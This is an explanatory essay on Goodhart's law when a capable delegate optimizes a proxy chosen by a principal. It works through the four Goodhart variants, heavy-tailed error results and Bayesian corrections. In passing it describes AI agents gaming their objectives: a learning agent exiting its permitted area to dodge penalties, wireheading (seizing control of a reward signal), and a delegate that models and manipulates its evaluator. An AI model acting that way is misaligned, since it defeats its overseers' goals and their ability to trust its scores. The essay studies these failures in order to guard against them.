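# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart when the optimizer is stronger than whoever chose the proxy

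## Handing a proxy to a stronger optimizer

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure correlated with something people want tends to lose that correlation once they use the measure to guide their decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who had monetary policy in mind. Writers on public policy, machine learning and AI safety have since adopted the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

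A person or an agent, the principal, wants something but cannot state it exactly. The principal picks a measurable stand-in, the proxy, and tells a delegate to increase it. The delegate is better at finding ways to increase the proxy than the principal is at checking their other effects.

Let the goal G be a function that gives each state of the world its value to the principal, and let the proxy M be a function that also gives each state a number. The error is X = M − G. If X is the same in every state, it does no harm, because M and G rank all states the same way. If X varies, a search for high M can succeed by finding states where either G or X is high. Optimization power is how far a process can push M above its value for a typical option.

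### Why the delegate has to be the more capable one

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this problem robust delegation and describe three forms of it in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. A human may build an AI system and want to rely on it to help with their goals. An agent may want to rely on its own future selves, which will have learned things and perhaps changed. In the hardest form, an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself, which must still be trustworthy and helpful. They compare the problem to human cases, such as a royal succession or the founding of an organization that is supposed to keep its purpose over time.

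Demski and Garrabrant argue that a delegate needs to be more capable than the principal, or making one would not be worthwhile. This is true when the principal's own ability is the limiting factor, but not of delegation in general, since people often hand work to their equals to save time. A principal that cannot reach its goals alone needs a delegate that can learn things the principal does not know and use skills the principal lacks. The same knowledge and skills that make the delegate useful also make it hard to supervise, because a principal who approved every step would have to understand every step. The delegate therefore needs some freedom, and the principal has to trust it in much the same way that people visiting a strange city plan the route in advance and leave the individual steps to their later selves.

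Even a perfectly willing delegate has difficulties, because it must act in situations the principal could not understand and pursue goals it can see are inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler, who will seem to want almost anything if you frame the questions the right way. They therefore do not treat malice as the central problem. The trouble with asking for a delegate that is not malicious, they write, is that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

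### Goodhart's remark and the four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had until then had the most stable relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the damage looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. In *Problems of monetary management*, Goodhart (1975) concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in a short reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). He explains there that people under a new form of control have a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target, and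 the authorities have a reason to let them, so as to claim a success. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In the paper's basic model, a single actor, the regulator, sets a threshold c for the proxy M and admits only those states s for which M(s) ≥ c. A higher threshold means stronger optimization. The regulator both chooses the proxy and applies the pressure, whereas in delegation the principal chooses M and the delegate determines how high it goes and by what route.

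The paper sorts Goodhart effects into four variants, which Garrabrant first proposed in a December 2017 blog post. His running example used height as a proxy for basketball ability.

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error: height does help, but a random seven-footer (2.13 m) in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player of the day, who stood 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m).
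- In extremal Goodhart, the proxy takes a value so far from the usual that its old relationship to the goal no longer holds: Robert Wadlow, at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) the tallest person on record, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.
- In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy and the goal stays where it was, because the correlation between them did not come from the proxy's causing the goal: a person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
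- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims learns which proxy is in use and turns it to its own ends: players who hope for a professional contract lie about their height.

The causal example swaps the roles, making height the goal and skill the proxy. With the original roles, a coach might notice that tall teams win and give the players high heels. The players would measure taller, but they would run more slowly and hurt their feet.

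### Selecting and intervening

In the heels example, unlike the other cases, somebody has changed the proxy instead of choosing by it. Selection keeps the options with a high M without changing them, as when a scout signs the tallest player at a trial. Intervention changes M or one of its causes. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional and extremal effects need only selection, while a causal effect needs an intervention.

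A failure that followed from raising M was causal if it would have been avoided by instead selecting, from cases that arose on their own, one with an equally high M. For example, naturally tall recruits play better on average, but wearing heels doesn't improve a recruit's play. Adversaries don't fit neatly under selection or intervention, since they can use whichever suits them.

A capable delegate will usually both select among options and act on the world. Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which can try any option, see how good it is and try again, from control processes, which get only one path through the world. Simulated annealing, a search algorithm that tests one candidate solution after another, is a selection process, and a heat-seeking missile is a control process. A chess program combines the two, because it searches through many moves internally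 but cannot take back the one it plays. Demski thinks the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a delegate selects among plans in its model of the world, which exposes it to regressional and extremal error. It then intervenes in the world by carrying out the chosen plan, so the same plan can also go wrong through causal error.

### What "stronger" can mean

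Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski observes that this measure is fairly objective for a selection process, where one can compare the output with an option drawn at random. A controller takes only one path, so any comparison depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Strength is therefore hard to express as a single number, and such a number would also hide the different ways a delegate can outdo its principal. There are at least four of these, and each bears mainly on one of the four variants. This pairing is an interpretation added to the taxonomy, since Manheim and Garrabrant speak only of the amount of power directed at the proxy.

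The delegate may compare ten million candidates from the same population where the principal would have compared ten. The winner's M will then be higher, and ordinarily its X will be too. This is the regressional effect on a larger scale, and it doesn't require any of the candidates to be strange.

The ability to reach more unusual states is separate from the ability to search through many options. A delegate with better tools or better science can reach kinds of states that nobody had seen while M seemed to follow G, and one invention may be enough to get there. This exposes the principal to extremal failure, and the principal's past experience with the proxy gives little warning of it.

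A delegate may also have more ways to act on the proxy. A scout with a tape measure can only choose among candidates, but somebody who can alter the shoes, the tape or the written record can raise M in several ways without raising G. Causal failure grows with the number of things the delegate can alter, even if the delegate considers few options and none of them is unusual.

In the remaining sense of "stronger", the delegate models whoever evaluates it and has aims of its own. Adversarial Goodhart requires both. An agent with other aims would tend to reveal them if it didn't understand the evaluation. If it understood its evaluator perfectly but wanted only a high M, it could still do great damage, but the failure would be causal, since influencing the evaluator would be just another way to raise M.

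These abilities overlap. Enough draws from an ordinary population will eventually turn up something extraordinary. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently rich space of options is bound to contain some that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, so a broad search alone can produce an adversary where there was none. They also suggest that the variants appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. It still helps a principal to know which ability is at issue. For example, confining a delegate to a fixed list of options removes most of its ways to influence the outcome but doesn't limit the length of the list.

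### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that the regressional variant should be called Goodhart's law. If the measure M correlates imperfectly with the goal G, a higher M still means a higher G on average throughout M's range, and none of the other three variants is at work, then M was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone optimized it and is no worse at the top of its range. The relationship has not collapsed, as Goodhart's wording requires, and M has not ceased to be a good measure, as Strathern's requires. The correlation coefficient usually drops when one looks only at a narrow band of high scores, but the critique treats this as beside the point. It would reserve the term for failures beyond the irreducible error of any imperfect measure.

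The critic is right about the history. Goodhart was describing people who change their behaviour, and his later work does the same. In the model in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data, and future agents then manipulate the inputs at a known cost. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original formulations were about.

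The regressional variant is worth keeping for practical reasons. Demski and Garrabrant note that an estimate that is right on average across all options is not right on average for the option that has the highest estimate. A principal who budgets on the estimate for the delegate's chosen option will predictably be disappointed, even though the relation between height and ability has not changed. A principal who does not know how much disappointment to expect from this effect cannot tell when one of the worse failures has begun. Whether the effect stays mild also depends on how X is distributed, which the critic's example does not specify.

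The critic also finds the adversarial variant too broad, and notes that, unlike the others, it is defined in terms of agents rather than statistics. Categories defined in different terms are hard to prove exclusive or exhaustive, though the critic has mostly accepted this. To illustrate the breadth, the critic sketches several ways a principal can get a delegate's incentives wrong. Bonuses for reported earnings encouraged executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, to inflate the reports. A learning agent that was supposed to navigate a room left the permitted area at once, because it lost less reward by ending the episode early than by staying and collecting penalties. Only the executives deceived anybody, and the learning agent is not an adversary by the definition above, since it had no goal beyond its M.

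Manheim replied beneath the post that he and Garrabrant had themselves described this variant as less clear than the others, and he pointed to his own attempt to divide it up. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes five failures among several agents: accidental steering, in which agents jointly push a system past a point none would have reached alone; coordination failure; adversarial misalignment; spoofing or filtering another agent's inputs; and co-opting another agent's goal. In his reply, Manheim added that all five are underlying single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" is a different kind of label from the other three, since it identifies who drives M and G apart rather than how.

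One can also remove the mismatch by describing everything in the same terms. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz treats every Goodhart problem as a mistake about a causal diagram, whether about which variables influence which, the form of the influence, or the random part. Adversarial Goodhart then becomes a special case of the environment changing between the time the principal learns the diagram and the time of action. This obscures a difference, because environments also change by accident, and accidental changes aren't aimed at a proxy's weak point. Mateusz acknowledges the difference elsewhere in the post, warning that measures chosen against random noise will likely fail against noise that somebody has selected to do harm.

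Whether four variants are enough is also unsettled. Manheim speaks of the single-agent categories as complete, but Demski and Garrabrant claim only that there are at least four mechanisms, and they leave one important case, wireheading, unclassified. In wireheading, an agent that works for a reward signal seizes control of the signal. This could count as extremal, since very high scores tend to lie among such outliers, or as causal, since seizing the signal breaks its link to the desired behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant also leave open the possibility that it is a fifth type.

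*Embedded Agency* and its critics agree that there are distinctions to draw between kinds of Goodhart failure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* proposes instead that all Goodhart-like phenomena share a single core. Wherever pursuing a goal depends on optimizing an imperfect proxy in a complex system, it argues, pressure pushes the proxy away from the goal. That may well be true, but a principal could still need the finer division, because different failures call for different corrections. A scout can correct for the luck in a tall recruit's trial by expecting a little less of him, but the same correction would not account for the difficulty Wadlow had walking because of his extreme height.

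## Regressional Goodhart: selecting the error along with the goal

Because M = G + X, a high score can come from either G or X. A search based only on M therefore selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant model X as normally distributed (bell-curve) noise and conclude that the effect "cannot be avoided" when the metric is inexact.

### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose that G and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum M then has mean 0 and variance 2. If an option scores M = m, G and X have the same expected value by symmetry, and these expected values must add up to m, so E[G | M = m] = E[X | M = m] = m/2.

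A delegate now draws n options at random and picks the one with the highest M. If e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected M is √2 × e(n), because M has a standard deviation of √2. Its expected G is half of that.

| Options searched (n) | Winner's expected M | Winner's expected G | Expected G of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
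| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A principal who takes the winning score at face value will overestimate G by an average of 1.09 with ten options and 3.44 with a million. The stronger search more than triples both this overestimate and the expected G of the chosen option. Expected G rises with M across its whole range, so a principal with no other information should still prefer the option with the top score. This is why Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four, as well as the hardest to avoid.

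The even split between G and X comes from their equal variances. For independent normal variables with mean 0, the general formula is E[G | M = m] = ρ²m, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that compares Goodhart's law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, combines this split with the standard approximation that the highest of n scores grows in proportion to √(2 ln n). However large n becomes, a share ρ² of the gain is real and the rest is waste. Doubling the winning score that n options would give takes roughly n⁴ options. Improving the proxy increases the share that is real, to about 81% at ρ = 0.9.

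### The optimizer's curse and the tails coming apart

Decision analysts knew this effect before anyone classed it under Goodhart's law. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect the recommended alternative to be worth less than its estimate. They suggest that this may be one reason decision makers become sceptical of such analyses, and they propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates.

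Unbiased estimates still lead to a predictable error. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average for options of a given true value, so that E[M | G = g] = g. But the decision maker needs options with a given estimate to be worth that much on average, so that E[G | M = m] = m. In the normal example above, the first condition holds exactly, but the second fails because E[G | M = m] is m/2.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. When they are 2 apart, it falls to 0.21 and the analyst picks the best 92% of the time. The figures 0.54 and 0.21 come from Smith and Winkler's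 2007 correction to the paper, which originally printed 0.22 and 0.05. Disappointment is greatest when the three alternatives are equally good and the choice can do no harm, so its size is a poor measure of how much the principal has lost.

Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, asks why the tallest basketball players are not the best ones, and why the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the best of their time. Being too tall may reduce agility, but Lewis thinks the pattern is too common for such trade-offs to explain all of it. In his toy model, a person's wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, they will be about average in conscientiousness as a group, and probably none of them will be two standard deviations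 above average in it. Several hundred people will be at three standard deviations in intelligence, and a few of them will also be at two in conscientiousness. Their total of five exceeds the typical total of four in the more intelligent group. The very richest people are therefore unlikely to be the very smartest, even though the smartest group is richer on average.

In this model, the proxy doesn't overstate the expected total, because it leaves out part of the goal but contains no noise of its own. Someone at +4 in intelligence has an expected total of exactly 4. There is still a gap between the option that M picks and the best one available, shown in the last column of the table above. Measured in standard deviations, the expected outcome is the proxy times the correlation ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a person four standard deviations above the mean on the proxy will on average be two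 above it on the outcome. (Lewis states this for R², the squared correlation, but the rule holds for the correlation itself.) His practical advice also fits the table. The charity that somebody rates highest is probably not the best one, but it is still their best bet because they don't know which one is better.

### Where a stronger search stops helping

The comforting part of this result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose instead that half of the options are good, with G = 1, and half are bad, with G = 0, and that the delegate keeps only options whose M exceeds a threshold. A bad option needs one more unit of error than a good one to exceed it. How much this protects the principal depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table gives the share of good options among those above the threshold.

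| Distribution of the error X | M ≥ 2 | M ≥ 4 | M ≥ 6 | M ≥ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 98% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, where X exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1 | 85% | 67% | 61% | 51% |

With normal errors, each further unit of error is harder to reach than the last, so raising the bar increasingly favours good options. With exponential errors, each further unit is equally hard to reach, so raising the bar removes good and bad options in the same proportion. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a delegate that raises the bar from 2 to 100 loses nearly all that the principal had gained from selection.

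El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a more general treatment in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They take the top fraction α of options by M and study how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. Goodhart is weak if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

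When both G and X are normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reaches zero at a definite point, after which G stays level. If the error averages 0.1, the average G is about 0.90 for both the top tenth of options and the top millionth. With power-law errors and the same bounded goal, G rises at first, then falls back to what a random choice would have given. The correlation among the selected options can fall to about −1/2. An option with a low G needed a large error to be selected, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to exceed the required size, so the highest scores among the selected options tend to belong to the worse ones.

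Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa prove two related results in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023), also for independent G and X. If large errors become rare faster than exponentially and G has no upper limit, expected G grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than the goal's, expected G returns to its average over all options. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed error can cause a similar failure in training that penalizes a language model for moving away from its starting point.

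One commenter on the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic", since the principal only ends up where it started. Independence does guarantee that the options that clear the bar are no worse on average than the whole population, because a higher G can only help an option clear it. Thomas and Kwa reply that the starting point may be bad enough. A method for aligning an AI system has failed if it produces no more value than a random draw from the untreated system. They argue that if the system is powerful enough to put the world into almost any state, a random state could itself be a global catastrophe.

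### How selective a principal can afford to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the case of a bounded goal and a power-law error. They suggest that selection becomes harmful when the selected fraction α falls to about ε, the standard deviation of the error X divided by that of the goal G. If G and X are independent, ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. At ρ = 0.9, the principal should be no more selective than taking the top 48% of options (the paper prints 49%). At ρ = 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

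These numbers hold only if the error is independent of the goal and has a power-law tail, and the goal is bounded, so that a high G cannot match a huge X. The rule is also an approximation for small ε, and 0.48 is hardly small, and it leaves out a constant that depends on how heavy the tail is. The numbers are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates for one bad case.

With normal errors, the same correlation allows far more selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a principal is essentially safe as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). At ρ = 0.99, this threshold is roughly the top one in fifty billion, compared with the top 14% under the rule of thumb. Expected G continues to rise even beyond that point.

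If the goal has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and M becomes a better guide the harder the delegate searches. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may happen very late. In the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, G and M have an overall correlation above 0.99999, and the proxy starts to fail at about the top one in four million options. A principal who tried a few thousand options would find the proxy excellent, because only a much stronger delegate would search far enough to reach the options where it fails.

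### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption but often implausible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop it in a simulation where an algorithm recommends content and adjusts its next recommendation up or down by a certain step, depending on the user's answer. The user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and M underestimates this drift. M and G had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 algorithms with different step sizes. The algorithm with the highest M scored 61,099 on M but only 986 on G, although another algorithm had a G of 56,539. This toy model produces a strong Goodhart effect from one wrong parameter, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that it is compelling evidence about real systems.

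When X depends on G, the outcome can also be worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which X has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G, but a heavier tail where G is lower. As the delegate pushes M up, its choices come increasingly from the region with the heaviest tail, and expected G falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and redefines the categories by what happens to G itself. The correlation alone can mislead. In the best-of-n example, the correlation between M and G falls from 0.71 over all options to about 0.25 within the top thousandth, yet G keeps growing. The paper calls such a case benign, because G still goes to its maximum while the correlation vanishes. It calls the effect weak if expected G stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong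 if expected G falls to its minimum.

They first let G and X be jointly normal with any covariance. For a high bar m, the expected goal is then approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of X and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes a + c positive, and so G grows with m. But a + c is also the covariance of G with M. The result therefore needs only that the proxy and the goal have a positive correlation to begin with. A principal who somehow knew that everything was jointly normal could check this on ordinary options and rely on it at the extremes.

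Their second case has a heavy-tailed error, and options with low G tend to have large errors. G has a mean of 1 and cannot go below 0. Among options whose error is more than ten times its smallest possible value, the average G is 0.01 if the error's density falls off as x⁻³ and 0.0001 if it falls off as x⁻⁵. As that threshold rises, expected G goes to 0, which is strong Goodhart, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. The lighter tail is therefore worse here, the reverse of the result for independent errors. This single constructed example doesn't show that light tails are generally worse, but it does show that the tail of the error alone isn't enough to judge a proxy.

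Even normal errors can make selection on M fail when they depend on G. In an example from a comment beneath Thomas and Kwa's post, G is standard normal, M is exact for every option with G above 1 or below −1, and the options in between have normal errors with standard deviation 2. Although M is unbiased at every level of G and exact for the best options, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, and expected G stays below 1 however high the threshold is set. If the best options had the same noisy errors as the rest, expected G would grow without limit as the threshold rose. The benign result therefore depends on the best options being overestimated as often as the mediocre ones.

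### What ordinary cases cannot show the principal

In all of these examples, the outcome depends on rare errors, which a principal will seldom have seen. If the earlier best-of-n model has a flaw that gives one option in 100,000 an extra 50 points of error, a principal who audits 1,000 random options, measuring both M and G for each, will miss the flaw 99% of the time. The flaw lowers the overall correlation between M and G only from 0.707 to 0.703.

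A delegate that searches 1,000 options will usually also miss the flaw and achieve an expected G of about 2.27. A delegate that searches a million will find about ten flawed options and pick the highest-scoring one. Its M will be above 50 and its expected G about 1.1, less than half the weaker delegate's. Both delegates drew from the population that the principal audited, so the failure doesn't require states unlike any observed.

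This flawed error is not even heavy-tailed in the technical sense, because errors well beyond 50 are again as rare as in a normal distribution. The theorems describe what happens as the selection threshold rises without limit, but a real search stops at some point. The principal therefore needs to know the shape of the error over the range that this particular delegate can reach.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating that shape among their open problems. Computing X for an option requires knowing its G, which the principal finds hard to measure. The principal would also have to find out whether X depends on G, and would often be working from a biased sample. Collecting more ordinary cases is slow, because seeing the top millionth requires auditing something like a million options, and a principal who could do that would have less need of a delegate. The principal could instead fit a distribution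 to the available cases and extrapolate. But distributions that look alike in the middle can have quite different tails, so the answer would depend largely on which distribution the principal chose.

Knowing how a measure works can help when a sample cannot. If an instrument cannot err by more than a fixed amount, for example, its error has no heavy tail. Thomas and Kwa apply this to humans rating alignment research written by an untrusted AI. Since nobody knows how the true quality of such research is distributed, they advise looking for an evaluator whose errors are light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several measures with independent errors. A plain average would reduce the variance, but its error would have a tail as heavy as the heaviest among the individual measures' errors, so they point to estimators from robust statistics, which limit how far a single extreme value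 can move the result.

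## Correcting the proxy by Bayesian estimation

A principal who knows how a proxy tends to go wrong can remove the expected error from each score before relying on it. The principal replaces each raw score m with E[G | M = m], the average value of the goal among options with that score. Statisticians call this a Bayesian estimate because it combines the score with a prior, a probability distribution describing what options are like before anyone scores them. *Robust Delegation*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the web version of the part of *Embedded Agency* on this problem, offers this correction as its first remedy.

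When G and X are independent and normal with mean 0, the correction multiplies every score by ρ², the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. If G and X have equal variances, this halves every score and removes the predictable disappointment. The order of the scores stays the same, however, so the delegate picks the same option as before, and the principal gets an unbiased forecast but no better outcome.

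### When the correction changes the choice

The correction improves the outcome only if it reorders the options. This can happen when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose G has mean 0 and variance 1. One option scores 3 on a measure with error variance 1, and another scores 4 on a measure with error variance 4. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 0.8, so the option with the lower raw score is the better choice.

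MIRI gives a more striking example, in which G is normal with variance 1 and M is G plus or minus 10, with even odds. The correlation between M and G is only about 0.1, yet M contains almost all the information about G. Working through Bayes' rule gives

E[G | M = m] = m − 10 tanh(10m),

which is very nearly m − 10 for positive scores and m + 10 for negative ones. A score of 9 almost certainly means that G is −1, and a score of −8 that G is 2. A delegate that maximizes the raw score would prefer the 9.

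The raw search in effect ignores every option with a negative error, which is about half of them. With ten options, its choice has an expected G of 1.12, compared with 1.54 for a search on the corrected score. With 1,000 options, the values are 3.04 and 3.24, and with a million the gap is about 0.14. The correction raises expected G roughly as much as doubling the number of options would, which is a small gain for a delegate that already searches widely.

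The gain is much larger when errors follow a power law. In the earlier example, where half of the options are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), 92% of options that score almost exactly 2 are good, but only 51% of those that score 100 are. A delegate that maximized the corrected score would therefore choose options just above 2 over those with very high scores. It would do this without a separate instruction to hold back, provided it knew that the errors have a power-law tail.

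### A second measure in place of a prior

Garrabrant proposed a way to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's true value, G, without knowing the distribution of the error. The principal needs two measures, M₁ = G + X₁ and M₂ = G + X₂, whose errors are independent. The delegate picks the option with the highest M₁, and the principal then reads M₂ for that option alone. Selecting on M₁ favours a high X₁ but doesn't affect X₂, so M₂ is right on average for the winner. With 1,000 options and equal variances, the winner averages 4.58 on M₁ and 2.29 on both M₂ and G. Machine-learning researchers use the same method when they test a model on data they held out of training.

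A single reading of M₂ can still be far off, and the method improves only the forecast. If the principal had let the delegate select on the average of the two measures, the expected G would have been about 2.65, but no unused measure would have been left to check the result. The principal also gradually loses this check by rejecting each winner that does badly on M₂ and asking for another, because M₂ then becomes part of the selection.

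Independent errors are also harder to secure when the delegate is stronger. Two measures may have unrelated errors on ordinary options but share a flaw that appears only on rare ones. A wide enough search on M₁ will find those rare options, and M₂ will overrate them too.

### What the prior has to contain

Two principals can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach very different estimates because their priors differ, as the earlier example of a hidden flaw shows. One option in 100,000 had an extra 50 points of error, and the highest score among a million options was about 52. A principal who knew of the flaw would estimate that option's G at about 1 and choose an unflawed option instead, with an expected G of about 3.4. If the principal's prior left out the flaw, they would halve the top score and expect a G of 26.

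Guarantees for Bayesian methods therefore usually depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world it reasons about cannot generally satisfy this assumption. The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold even one fully accurate model of it, and evidence cannot single out a hypothesis the agent never considered.

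The Bayesian estimate can also be hard to compute. MIRI gives an example from learning theory, where calculating the Bayesian expected error of a learned rule on new cases is often infeasible. Even after doing the calculation, one would still have to ask whether the prior matched the world.

Optimization makes a poor prior more harmful. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the region where the designers have data on true value, so the estimates for those actions come mostly from the prior. MIRI asks whether anyone could trust a prior to find the problems in proposals highly optimized to score well under that prior. A human's judgement could not be trusted under those conditions, so a system that judged value exactly as a human does could not be trusted either.

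### Whose prior it is

If the principal calculates the correction and gives the delegate the corrected score, that score is a new proxy. The delegate will find options whose value the principal's prior overestimates, and a better search will find larger overestimates. The principal's prior is also less informed than the delegate's, since the principal engaged the delegate for its knowledge.

The delegate may well know about the flaw in the proxy M. But a delegate instructed to raise M has no use for an estimate of the goal G, and the flaw is a good place for it to look for high scores. Its knowledge protects the principal only if it is trying to estimate and increase G. MIRI describes such an arrangement, due to Daniel Dewey, in which the agent judges plans by its current estimate of the principal's utility function (a function that assigns a value to each outcome). The agent starts from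 a prior over possible utility functions, which humans have to supply, and updates it as it learns.

A strong delegate can predict the effects of a drug better than any doctor, but it can't work out from pharmacology whether a patient would accept a shorter life in exchange for less pain. It has to infer that from what people say and do, using the principal's rules about what counts as evidence of a preference, and the principal may get those rules wrong.

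### Demski and Armstrong on uncertainty about the goal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has defended this approach in a series of posts. He claims that a delegate with the right uncertainty about the goal can maximize expected utility without running into Goodhart's law. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong (2018) imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. Spending x on a variable raises it from 0 to √x. The agent knows that humans care about five specific variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100.

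An agent told to maximize the average of the five known variables spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at 0. If it instead maximizes the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, it spreads its budget across them. When all variables cost the same, the five known ones end at about 8.2 and the others at about 0.8.

Armstrong then makes up to 99 of the uncertain variables forty times as hard to raise, and the agent almost ignores them. He finds this unsatisfactory because human value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can spoil the rest. So he redefines the goal as the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. With 40 hard-to-raise variables, at least one of them almost certainly matters, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level, about 0.6. The agent is still an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and its caution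 comes from what Armstrong put into the utility function.

Armstrong (2019) extended the argument in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, concluding that if we account properly for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all." Two months later, Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian reasoning does not fully defeat even the regressional variant, and withdrew his earlier claim that it did.

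Demski's initial intuition is that a weighted average of somewhat wrong utility functions is itself somewhat wrong, so if such functions are unsafe to optimize, the average is too. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason to think the failure would be milder.

A later theorem gives this intuition some support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a reward function that scores only outcomes and that the principal fixes before the delegate learns about its environment. A mixture with fixed weights is a function of this kind. They ask how much information about G it must contain if a fully capable delegate is to achieve at least a value v, the threshold for avoiding catastrophe. Under their assumptions,

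information ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ ε).

Here p is the highest average probability with which the delegate could bring about any particular outcome. The value ε is slightly above what results from maximizing an arbitrary reward function, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far v is from ε. The factor 1/p arises because the delegate may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward function must identify many alternatives.

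The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues have much more extreme values in mind. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future course of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others or, in an extension, gives information only about outcomes in the same group. Human preferences surely have more pattern than that, and the theorem does not establish how many bits the pattern would save.

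The bound doesn't cover a delegate that keeps learning about G after it has started learning about its environment. A commenter on Demski's post relied on this kind of learning, arguing that when plausible goals conflict over a plan, a well-designed agent would find it worthwhile to ask the principal before acting. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks and eventually stops being worthwhile, at which point some conflict may remain. The agent then optimizes the average score across the remaining goals. Plans similar to those it has had feedback on score moderately well under every remaining goal. But there are many more unfamiliar plans, and their scores vary more from goal to goal, so the highest average may well go to an unfamiliar plan that scores terribly under one goal but well enough under the others to make up for it.

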